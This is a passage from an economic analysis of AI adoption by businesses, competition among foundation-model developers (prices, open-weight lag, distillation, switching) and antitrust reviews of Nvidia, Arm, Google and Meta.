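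Electricity needed new power stations and wires, whereas AI arrives over networks, computers and phones that people already have, so a firm can start using a new model on the day of its release. This is a good explanation for the speed of first use. Finland's rise from 38% to 55% of businesses in a year could not have happened if each business had needed new machinery. It is a weaker reason to expect fast reorganisation, because factory owners in 1910 who could buy cheap power still took years to rearrange their machines.

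AI can do part of the co-invention itself, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. An agent can write the program that connects a model to a firm's records, test it and rewrite it when the firm's needs change. In the 2023 exposure scores, tasks that needed such software made up at least twice as large a share as tasks that needed only a chat window. If agents write that software cheaply, much of the delay could disappear. Agents already write much of the new software at some companies.

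The disagreement then depends on how much of the cost of co-invention is software. Suppose that adopting AI in a hospital department costs 100, with 40 for software and 60 for retraining staff, changing routines and settling who is responsible for errors. If agents cut the software cost by 90%, the total falls to 64. If software instead accounts for 80 of the 100, the same cut brings the total down to 28. Nobody has good figures for this split, and it must differ greatly between an online shop and a hospital.

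The earlier history of hospital records can support either side. Hospitals that had bought the software but had no skilled technology workers nearby still had higher costs six years later. Narayanan and Kapoor could point out that having the software was not enough. But agents might also take over the missing specialists' work of adapting software to a particular hospital. An agent could not settle the dispute that Agrawal and colleagues imagined in the emergency department, where better predictions caused conflict between doctors and administrators. That requires people with different interests to reach an agreement, or somebody with the authority to impose one.

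Recent surveys suggest that businesses have adopted AI slightly faster than they expected. According to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper described by TechInformed, just over 20% of businesses in late 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. By April the expected rate for the autumn was about 22%, according to Bonney and colleagues, and the actual rate in early October was 24.6%.

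A better test would be whether small firms catch up, since they have the fewest specialists and would gain most from agents that replace specialists. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau found growth in AI use among firms with at least 20 employees but no significant change among smaller ones. From spring to October, the rate of use rose from less than 20% to 23.3% among firms with one to four employees, and from 37% to 40.7% among the largest firms. These gains are similar in percentage points, so the smallest firms kept pace over the summer without narrowing the gap.

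If agents take over much of co-invention, the firms that supply them may keep more of the profit from it. A hospital that works out its own way of using a model owns the result, but if it pays for a developer's agent to do this, the developer may be able to sell the same solution to other hospitals.

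## Market data on entry, prices and switching

How much profit suppliers of AI agents can keep depends on how many there are and how easily customers can switch between them. No single number measures both. Aoki (2026), in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, proposes a dashboard of six measures: market power, entry and scaling, innovation, market mobility (how often firms change places), switching, and access to strategic inputs. The weights on these measures would differ between technologies and change over time. For foundation models, the data on entry and mobility are good, the data on switching are patchy, and data on market power are very scarce because developers seldom publish what a model costs to run.

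Many of the figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through one account. It measures use in tokens, the word fragments that suppliers use to bill for text. *AI Premium*, a study of 380 trillion of these tokens, estimates that OpenRouter accounts for about 2% of worldwide use. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes OpenRouter's customers as the part of the market most sensitive to price and capability. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and model developers' own consumer products, such as ChatGPT.

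### Developers near the frontier

The company Artificial Analysis tests models and combines the results into a capability index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58 points on 23 October 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had 55, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google tied at 53. Four developers therefore had a model within five points of the top.

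Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead five days later, and Anthropic had regained it with Claude Fable 5.2 by 18 November, according to posts by Artificial Analysis. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each stayed on top for about a year, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), a study by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues of data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud.

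A high rank is weak evidence of market power, which is the ability to keep prices above cost without losing too many customers. Gemini 4 Carbon was open only to selected users when it took first place. Ranks also depend on the test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shares first place with Opus 5.5 on Epoch AI's index (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), although it was five points behind on the other index. Most customers also do not buy the best model. In December 2025 the top model on OpenRouter scored over 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 90% of tokens came from models at about 0.6 or below. A company whose model ranks third but is built into a widely used web browser could have more market power than the leader.

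Entry has been common among open-weight developers and hosts but rare among developers of closed models. Demirer and colleagues report that during 2025 the number of models that had appeared on OpenRouter rose from 253 to 651, and the number of developers from 43 to 85. The number of hosts, which run models on their own computers and charge by the token, rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 a year later. Of the 85 developers, 75 published their models' weights. The number of developers with closed models stayed at ten from April to December.

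A shortage of computing capacity helps explain why a new developer might give its model away. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own computers. Moonshot gains users it could not have served, but those companies collect the fees.

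### The lag of open-weight models

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The best open-weight model's lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better one. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, so the lag has not shrunk steadily.

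How far open models lag behind the leading models varies with the task. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months in general capability since January 2026, but Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer one in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on tests with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the 8–10 month figure may be closer to what a customer with an unusual task would find.

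Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months on METR's measure, the length of software task that a model can complete. It estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. These figures imply that closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long, and that open models would catch up in about 11 months if both rates continued, though this projection extends two short trends a long way. Developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which Raschka's comparison would not show.

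The lag before an open-weight model matches a new model limits how long the developer can charge extra for a given capability. Suppose the new model earns $2 billion a month above its running costs until it is matched, and nothing afterwards. The developer then earns $6 billion if the lag is three months and $12 billion if it is six. In practice the income falls more gradually, because many customers stay.

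### Distillation as a cheap way in

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The follower sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Opus 5.5 cost $20 per million output tokens in October 2026, so a million answers of 10,000 tokens each would cost $200,000, a tiny fraction of the billions that leading developers spend on research. The follower still needs a base model to train and computers to serve its customers.

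Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation in talks as a standard technique. One US official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American models. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

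The size of the lag cannot settle this disagreement. A company that copies a leader's answers has to wait for the leader's model to come out, but a company that has fewer chips or learns from published research would also run some months behind. If the leaders managed to block distillation and the lag then grew well beyond its usual range, the US official's view would look stronger.

Like competition from free models, distillation helps the firms that build on foundation models but leaves the leaders less money for the next generation.

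### How fast prices have fallen

Everyone who measures the price of a given level of capability finds a steep fall, but the estimates differ enormously. They include those of *The Price of Progress* (2025), which combines benchmark results with archived price lists, and Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?*

| Source | What it follows | Fall in price, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Cheapest model at GPT-4's level, over two years | About 32-fold |
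| Epoch AI | GPT-4's score on PhD-level science questions | 40-fold |
| Epoch AI | Various scores on six benchmarks | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| Toulouse School of Economics | GPT-4-class capability, first 16 months | About 6-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | A given benchmark score | Closer to 10-fold than 1,000-fold |

The first row shows a thousandfold fall in price over two years. It tracks the price of the cheapest model available, which may be a small model that performs better on tests than in practical use. The fall in price per token can also overstate how much customers save. If a new model costs a tenth as much per token but uses five times as many tokens per answer, the customer's bill falls only by half.

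Even so, AI prices have fallen faster than those of earlier general technologies. According to a later version of the study by Demirer and colleagues, quoted in the blog post *KI ist anders*, computing, internet transit and genome sequencing all took much longer than AI to become a thousand times cheaper.

Customers have mostly used the savings to buy better models. Throughout 2025, the average price paid on OpenRouter stayed near $1 per million input tokens and $2–4 per million output tokens, while the median capability of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44. Developers of closed models tend to keep a model's price fixed and release a better model at the same price, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet. Weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for open models.

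Open-weight models are much cheaper than closed models of similar capability. Demirer and colleagues regress the logarithm of price on capability and other features, and find a coefficient of about −2 for being open. This means an open model costs around 87% less than a comparable closed one (e^(−2) ≈ 0.135). The discount looks smaller among the best models. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed one. Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale in October at half the price of Opus 5.5 and the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Developers of open models apparently charge more as their models approach the frontier.

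Hosts of the same open-weight model charge widely different prices, even though they all run the same file. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when a host cuts its price by 10%, its use rises by only about 11% in the short run. Standard pricing theory implies that a seller facing such a weak response would keep about 90% of its price as margin (1/1.11). That seems implausibly high when customers can get the same model elsewhere, so they probably respond more strongly over months than over days.

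Hosts running the same model file can also differ in quality. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on competing hosts. One host's version was nearly normal on knowledge questions but failed badly at multi-step reasoning. More expensive hosts were consistently faster, but price did not reliably predict quality. A customer who has found a host that works therefore has some reason to stay with it even if another is cheaper.

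### What each market share measures

Three sources differ widely on who leads the market. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports shares of companies' spending on language models. Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) tracks which AI suppliers Ramp's customers pay. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports shares of the tokens processed through OpenRouter.

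| Source | Unit | Customers covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, 2025 | Estimated dollars | Enterprises | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% |
| Ramp, July 2026 | Businesses that pay anything | Over 70,000 US businesses | Anthropic ahead of OpenAI for the first time |
| *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, July 2026 | Tokens | Mostly app developers | Closed models of the four leading US developers: 23% |

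The fall in token share is probably larger than the fall in share of spending. Closed models had about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025, when they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models cost $0.23. At those prices, a 23% share of tokens would still account for about 71% of spending if all the other tokens went to open models. Use of the leading developers' models on OpenRouter was also still growing.

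The spending figures show that a market can change leaders while becoming more concentrated. In 2023 OpenAI had 50% of enterprise spending, Anthropic 12% and Google 7%. By 2025 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, but the three companies' combined share had risen from 69% to 88%. These estimates deserve some caution because they are based on surveys by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Ramp's payment records also point to Anthropic's rise.

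The size of the market depends on which payments are counted. In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, the analyst Azeem Azhar puts AI revenue at $110 billion over the twelve months to June 2026. That figure includes both what customers pay developers and what developers pay cloud companies for training. If a bank pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic spends $60 of it renting computers for training, the total rises by $160.

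### Switching and multihoming

Multihoming, the use of several competing suppliers at once, makes it easier for a customer to shift work away from one that raises its prices. Ramp found that 52% of the businesses that use either OpenAI or Anthropic use both. This seems inconsistent with Azure's records from mid-2025, in which slightly more than half of firms used only one model in a given month and most of the rest gave over 90% of their use to a single model. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most firms that use several models are experimenting.

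Ramp's data show which companies a business pays, while Azure's show which models it uses. Ramp counts a business as a customer of both OpenAI and Anthropic if the marketing department pays for ChatGPT and two programmers pay for Claude. Most of the widely used models on Azure at the time were OpenAI's, so a firm that used two of them counts as using several models even though both came from the same company. Neither source measures how much work a firm could move, or how fast.

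Much of the turnover among models happens within one developer's range. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash lost little. Gemini 2.0 Flash had mostly added new use rather than replacing use of other models. The ten leading models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had all come out since February, but some of that turnover came from customers upgrading to a newer model from the same developer. Developers' shares also changed. Anthropic reached 50% early in the year, Google passed 40% by the middle, and xAI took a large share from both after August.

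Ramp describes AI as a category with "low lock-in and minimal switching costs". *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that switching can become harder even as tokens get cheaper. One reason is prompt caching, in which a supplier stores the processed form of a long instruction and charges less to reuse it. The stored copy doesn't work with another supplier. Model developers also have their own formats for connecting a model to a firm's software, so switching means rewriting those connections.

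Ease of switching probably depends on the product. An employee can cancel a chat subscription in a minute, but a company whose agents work in its accounts and customer records has more to rebuild and retest if it changes supplier. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, enterprises rarely replace a supplier and usually add another. If agents account for a growing share of use, data from the years of chat subscriptions will overstate how easily customers can leave.

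The low use of cheap open models in 2025 may partly reflect what customers wanted, so it doesn't prove that switching is hard. One study estimated that moving work to these models would have saved customers about $25 billion a year. But Demirer and colleagues think the capability index may miss real differences between the models, and customers may also care about privacy or support. Some of the $25 billion could therefore have paid for things customers wanted.

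### Computing, applications and who pays for the rivalry

Most large customers buy closed models through a few cloud companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic's models, while only Google sells its Gemini models. Different clouds charge almost exactly the same for a given closed model, which Demirer and colleagues attribute to contracts that fix the price. Customers can therefore choose between clouds, but the clouds hardly compete on the price of the model. The clouds also have stakes in the developers, such as Amazon's $8 billion investment in Anthropic.

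According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter has been doubling every nine months. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Broadcom doubled its shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in a single quarter. TPUs give developers an alternative to Nvidia's chips, but Google also has its own frontier models.

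Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in its November 2026 securities filing, Fortune reported. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. No small entrant could sign such contracts. They are also a risk for Anthropic, which has to pay even if its growth slows. Its revenue growth had already fallen from about 144% a quarter to about 47%.

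Whether competition lasts depends partly on whether customers or investors are paying for it. The Toulouse School of Economics interprets the common practice of charging a flat price per token as a sign that suppliers are putting growth ahead of short-term profit. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, about 3% of its revenue, so its prices nearly covered its operating costs. That is only one company in one quarter, and other developers may depend much more on new investment. If that investment stopped, some of them would leave the market or raise their prices. Benchmark scores and price lists don't show how much a developer depends on investors. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) likewise considers the long-term prospects of open-weight models a question of economics more than of ability.

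Developers are also moving into applications, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has bought the programming tool Cursor and renamed it Grok Build, according to DevOps.com in December 2026. Enterprises spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, including $19 billion on applications. The $19 billion can include developers' own products, so it does not by itself show whether independent application firms are doing well.

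### Numbers that would tell four futures apart

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) builds four scenarios by varying how interchangeable models will become and how much capital a competitive model will require. Each scenario implies a different pattern in the market data.

| Scenario | Models interchangeable? | Capital needed | What the data would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Many developers near the frontier, and little extra charge for closed models |
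| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Few developers, with customers moving between them over small price differences |
| Specialized Frontiers | No | Low | Different leaders in different fields, many of them specialists |
| Big AI | No | High | Few developers, a lasting price premium and a growing open-weight lag |

The figures for late 2026 do not fit any of these closely. Benchmark scores make the best models look interchangeable, but customers have paid several times as much for closed models as for open ones with the same scores. The price gap is therefore a better indicator of interchangeability than the score gap, provided we know why it changes. If closed developers have to cut their prices, models are becoming interchangeable. If the gap narrows because Moonshot can charge more, Moonshot may be joining a small group of strong suppliers.

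Some evidence suggests separate markets for different uses. Demirer and colleagues measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. On OpenRouter in 2025, translation scored almost 8,000, about the same as two firms with shares of 89% and 11%. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000, and the market as a whole scored lower than the individual uses. But Google led in just over half of the uses, and the other leaders were mostly general developers too. Specialized Frontiers would require companies that lead in medicine or law without also competing everywhere else.

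The best measure of whether capital limits entry would be the number of developers that can pay for their next model out of revenue. The total number of developers is less reliable while investors cover losses. A short lag between frontier and open-weight models can also be misleading, because distillation could keep followers close even if building a frontier model independently cost far more than they could afford.

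Gahntz argues that, of four scenarios, only Big AI would justify the current valuations of the leading developers. Application firms do best where models become cheap and interchangeable, unless larger companies enter their markets. Suppliers of chips and computing capacity gain in all four scenarios, so cheaper models alone would not mean that the AI stack had become competitive.

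## Inquiries and cases by competition authorities

Competition authorities can demand the contracts among chip makers, cloud companies and model developers, which price lists and benchmark scores reveal little about. They can also read internal emails and question executives under oath. So far, they have learned more about chips, computing and distribution than about the models themselves.

| Matter | Layer of the AI stack | Feared harm |
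|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, which makes software for sharing AI chips | Chips and the software that manages them | Nvidia could make its chips work badly with rival software |
| Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face, a website for sharing open-weight models | Distribution to developers | Nvidia could steer developers towards its own chips |
| Arm's licensing of processor designs | Chips | Arm could offer worse terms to companies that compete with its own chips |
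| Google's payments for default placement | Distribution to consumers | Google could extend its search monopoly to AI assistants |
| Meta's terms for WhatsApp | Distribution to consumers | Meta could keep rival assistants away from WhatsApp's users |

### What the market studies found

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published an early study of foundation models in September 2023. The study found plenty of competition and proposed principles for protecting it, such as continued access to inputs and a real choice of models. By April 2024 the CMA was more worried. It had counted over 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. It feared that firms controlling computing or data could withhold them, that firms with many users could push their own AI on those users, and that partnerships could strengthen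 both kinds of firm. The count gave the CMA a list of deals to examine, though it is not evidence that any of them did harm.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) looked inside three of these partnerships. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, and Anthropic to hand over documents. A year later its staff described the terms behind more than $20 billion of investment:

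- The cloud companies got shares in the developers or rights to part of their revenue.
- They also got some rights to be consulted, some control, and some exclusivity.
- The developers had to spend much of the money on their investor's own cloud.
- The cloud companies could see confidential technical and financial information that other firms could not.

The spending commitments can make such investments cheaper than they look. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer that must spend it all on the company's cloud, and supplying the computing costs half the price charged. The $4 billion comes back as sales, so the stake costs the cloud company only the $2 billion it spends on providing the service. An ordinary investor would pay the full $4 billion for the same stake. The advantage disappears when computing is scarce, because the cloud company could have sold the same capacity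 to someone else.

The FTC's staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing capacity and skilled engineers, and harder for the partnered developers to switch cloud providers. The staff did not find that any of this had happened. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported releasing the report but objected to its discussion of possible harms. Later events partly support their objections. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and all three big cloud providers now sell Anthropic's models.

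The CMA reviewed the same partnerships under merger law but decided only whether it had the power to act, so its decisions do not show that the partnerships were harmless. In March 2025, it decided that Microsoft had influenced OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control. Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic also fell outside its powers.

### How small purchases escape review

Most authorities review a merger only if the companies are large enough, and many measure size by turnover, or annual sales. Under the EU's main test, at least two of the companies must each have sales of more than €250 million in the EU. An alternative test lowers this to €100 million. A start-up that is important to its industry can have sales far below either figure.

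Turnover measures what customers pay a firm, which may be much less than they would lose without its product. Suppose a start-up's software schedules work on 10,000 AI chips that cost $30,000 each, and raises the share of time they are busy from 50% to 60%. Without the software, customers would need 2,000 more chips, costing $60 million, to do the same work. If the start-up charges $200 a year per chip, its turnover is only $2 million. Many young companies charge nothing while they try to attract users.

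American law relies mainly on the price of the deal, with a basic threshold of roughly $130 million in 2026. Germany and Austria also have tests based on price. Such tests catch expensive purchases of firms with few sales, but they can miss deals that are not formally purchases. In 2024 Microsoft paid the AI developer Inflection for a licence and hired most of its staff. The CMA treated this as a merger and cleared it. The German authority also considered it a merger but found that it lacked jurisdiction because Inflection did too little business in Germany.

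Nvidia made a larger deal of this kind with the chip start-up Groq, for a reported $20 billion. It licensed Groq's technology and hired the start-up's top executives, including founder Jonathan Ross. US officials are examining whether Nvidia chose that structure to avoid a merger review, according to *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026).

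Since January 2025 the UK has had a merger test that depends mostly on the buyer. The CMA can review a purchase by a company with at least a third of a UK market and UK sales of over £350 million, however little the target sells, provided the target has some link to the UK. This test comes closest to addressing the problem, because the purchase of a small software firm may harm competition if the buyer is the dominant supplier of the chips the software runs on, even if most other buyers would raise no concern.

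### Nvidia and Run:ai

Run:ai is an Israeli start-up whose software divides work among the chips in a data centre. It had worked with Nvidia since 2020 (Wolters Kluwer). Nvidia agreed to pay $700 million for it (CTech, *EU approves Nvidia's $700M acquisition of Israeli startup Run:ai*). Yet the European Commission called Run:ai's revenues "negligible" in its December 2024 announcement (reproduced in IEU Monitoring, 2024).

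Italy's competition authority can "call in" some mergers below its usual thresholds if it sees a concrete risk to competition. It called in the deal and then referred it to the Commission. The Commission considered whether Nvidia could foreclose rivals by making its chips work badly with other firms' scheduling software, or by making Run:ai's software work badly with other firms' chips.

The Commission concluded that Nvidia was probably dominant in data-centre chips of this kind but had neither the ability nor the incentive to carry out the first plan. Run:ai's competitors confirmed that widely used tools keep Nvidia's chips compatible with other scheduling software. The second plan would achieve little because customers had good alternatives to Run:ai or could write their own software. The Commission cleared the deal without conditions.

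The finding on incentive is easy to believe. Suppose Nvidia makes $20,000 on a chip and $500 on the software for it. If sabotaging rival software won Nvidia ten software sales for every chip sale it lost, it would gain $5,000 for every $20,000 it lost.

The campaign group Article 19 (2024) had raised a different concern, that Run:ai would make Nvidia's leading chips perform better and so deepen customers' dependence on them. Better performance also benefits customers, so this argument needs evidence that rivals would eventually become too weak to compete. The Commission's answer also depends on the alternatives staying independent. In 2025 Nvidia bought SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on many supercomputers. An authority that approves each purchase because other suppliers remain can overlook the combined effect of several purchases.

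Nvidia won approval for its deal but still sued to challenge the Commission's right to review it. The lawsuit follows a 2024 judgment on the merger of Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines, and Grail, a cancer-test company with no European sales. The EU's highest court held that the Commission could not review a merger at the request of a national authority that had no power to review it under its own law. After that ruling, EU countries withdrew their requests for the Commission to examine Microsoft's deal with Inflection.

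Italy did have a power under its own law, so the issue in the new case is whether a discretionary power is enough for a referral. Nvidia argues that Italy's power is too loosely defined and is applied after the fact, so companies cannot know whether a deal needs approval (Official Journal of the European Union, *Action brought on 10 January 2025*, 2025). It also argues that Italy sent its request too late. At a hearing in March 2026, the judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in before Italian courts (Boyce, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in*, 2026). If they think Nvidia should have complained there, they may take the Italian decision as valid and rule only on the referral.

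A ruling is due in December 2026. It won't undo the purchase, but when Nvidia sued, Foo noted in Reuters that a win for the company could further limit the Commission's power over small deals. Digital Policy Alert makes the same point. Several other EU countries, including Ireland, Sweden and Denmark, also have call-in powers. If Nvidia loses, these powers become the Commission's main way to reach small AI deals, and companies will have to accept the uncertainty that Nvidia complains about.

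### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, a much larger target, for $12.9 billion. Developers use Hugging Face's website to share and download open-weight models. By Nvidia's count, it has more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, and over 200,000 companies use it.

By late October the US Justice Department was asking whether Nvidia's Hugging Face deal would let it "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia would want Hugging Face because people who download open models still need hardware to run them, whereas OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic are building their own chips to depend less on Nvidia (Fortune, 2026).

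If Nvidia owned Hugging Face, it could use the website to win chip sales. This incentive is the reverse of the one in the Run:ai case, where harming software rivals would have put valuable chip sales at risk. Suppose favouring Nvidia's chips drove away users worth $50 million a year to Hugging Face but sold 5,000 more chips at a profit of $20,000 each. Nvidia would gain $50 million overall, while an independent Hugging Face would have no reason to favour Nvidia's chips.

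Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will support every model builder and competing chips, and that nobody will need Nvidia hardware to use it. Access is easy to check, but smaller advantages for Nvidia's own products would be harder to police. Nvidia could change which models appear first in a search, which chip a menu suggests, or how soon a new model runs well on a competitor's hardware. It might also see what its rivals' customers download. Nvidia has its own models to promote and has released more than 500 on the site.

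On the other hand, a model is a file that its developer can easily post in several places. If Hugging Face became noticeably worse for users of other chips, developers could go elsewhere. How quickly they would move is uncertain, because many programs fetch models from Hugging Face automatically and someone would have to change them. The Justice Department can ask for internal records of how users reacted to earlier changes on the site, which would be better evidence than either side's predictions.

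The inquiry is part of a broader investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. Officials want to know whether Nvidia offered larger allocations of scarce chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to 鲍 in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. This would be tying, in which a seller makes the supply of one product depend on the purchase of another. The same report lists Run:ai and SchedMD among the deals under review. France is investigating Nvidia separately, and its regulator said in July that its investigation was almost complete, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*.

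No authority had sued over Nvidia's deal for Hugging Face by early December. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that the companies still plan to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve.

### Arm

Arm licenses the designs on which many companies base their processors, including central processors that work alongside AI chips in data centres. The reported US inquiry into Arm follows its move towards selling its own chips in competition with its licensees. In 2025 Qualcomm, one of the largest licensees, complained to authorities in the United States, Europe and South Korea that Arm was restricting access to its technology.

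The FTC confronted a similar danger in 2021, when it sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm for $40 billion. It argued that the deal would give Nvidia control over designs its rivals needed and access to their secrets. Nvidia dropped the deal two months later. Arm, however, does not need permission to start making chips. To stop Arm from treating licensees badly, an American authority would have to show that it was breaking monopoly law, which usually takes much longer than challenging a merger. Arm could also argue that another chip maker increases competition.

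### The Google remedies and the European cases

In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly by paying phone makers and browser companies to make its search engine the default. The payments totaled $26.3 billion in 2021. The case, filed in 2020, was not about AI, but much of the evidence at the 2025 hearings on remedies concerned it. Witnesses disclosed that Google was paying Samsung to install the Gemini assistant on phones and had turned down OpenAI's request to use Google's search results in ChatGPT.

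Judge Mehta's September 2025 ruling bars Google from making exclusive contracts for the Gemini app as well as for search. Google can still pay for placement, but its default agreements can last no more than a year. It must also share part of its search index and some data on users' searches with qualifying competitors, which can include AI companies.

The ban on exclusivity matters even though the payments continue. Suppose Google pays a phone maker $10 a phone to carry only Google's assistant, and a rival could afford $3 a phone to have its own assistant installed too. The phone maker would have to give up the $10 to accept the $3 under an exclusive contract, but can take both if exclusivity is banned. The rival still has to persuade people to open its app, though, and the app may get little attention if Google pays extra for the most prominent position.

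Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case", and he thought AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than any search company had been in decades. Fearing unintended effects, the Justice Department had already dropped its demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies such as Anthropic. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

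The European Commission also opened two cases in December 2025, one about distribution and one about data. The first is against Meta, whose new terms kept other companies' general AI assistants off WhatsApp while Meta's own remained. Two months later the Commission told Meta that it intended to order it to restore access while the investigation continued. In the second case, the Commission is examining whether Google uses publishers' articles and YouTube videos for its AI on unfair terms, and whether Google puts rival developers at a disadvantage by denying them the videos.

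In December 2026 the Commission adopted new merger guidelines, which apply to deals notified after 1 January 2027. EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) reports that they include the Commission's first guidance on "killer acquisitions", in which a company buys a possible future rival to get rid of it. They also contain an "Innovation Shield" for unproblematic deals involving research projects and start-ups. In *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* (2026), the law firm Cleary Gottlieb had interpreted the draft as tightening the rules for purchases by dominant companies. The guidelines explain how the Commission will judge a merger but do not change the turnover thresholds, so the Nvidia judgment may matter more for a company like Run:ai.

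### Whether to act early

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until January 2025, argued in 2023 that officials had been too slow to act as a few internet companies became dominant, and that they should not repeat the mistake with AI. The Google case supports this view, since the remedy came nearly five years after the complaint, and the contracts were much older than the complaint. So does the earlier Microsoft case, which came too late to save Netscape.

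The International Center for Law and Economics, an American research group sceptical of much antitrust intervention, argues that large stores of data and users do not decide who wins, because Google and Meta had both and OpenAI still led in chatbots. It also sees partnerships with cloud companies as the way new developers get the money and computing power to challenge incumbents. On this view, an authority that blocks these partnerships may protect the firms it is worried about.

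The market for models has so far developed much as the Center would expect, with four developers close to the top and prices falling. But OpenAI used Microsoft's money and computers to challenge Google, so its success is also evidence that a newcomer needed the backing of another giant. Rivalry among models is also weak evidence about Nvidia's position in chips or about who controls the space on a phone.

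Much of the dispute is about which mistakes are easier to correct. Suppose that blocking a harmless deal does the public 10 units of harm and allowing a harmful one does 60. Blocking is then better if the chance that the deal is harmful is above 10/70, or about 14%. If the authority could later undo most of the damage, so that a harmful deal did only 15 units of harm, the chance would have to exceed 10/25, or 40%. Someone who thinks a merged company is easy to separate will therefore want much stronger evidence before blocking a deal than someone who expects the company to become as entrenched as Google.

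Early action is also easier to defend when the remedy is easy to reverse than when it means breaking up a company or forbidding an investment. A court can end a ban on exclusive contracts that proves unnecessary, but a start-up that failed because it could not sell itself cannot be revived. An order like the one the Commission planned for WhatsApp would be easy to reverse, provided that admitting other assistants does not damage the service.

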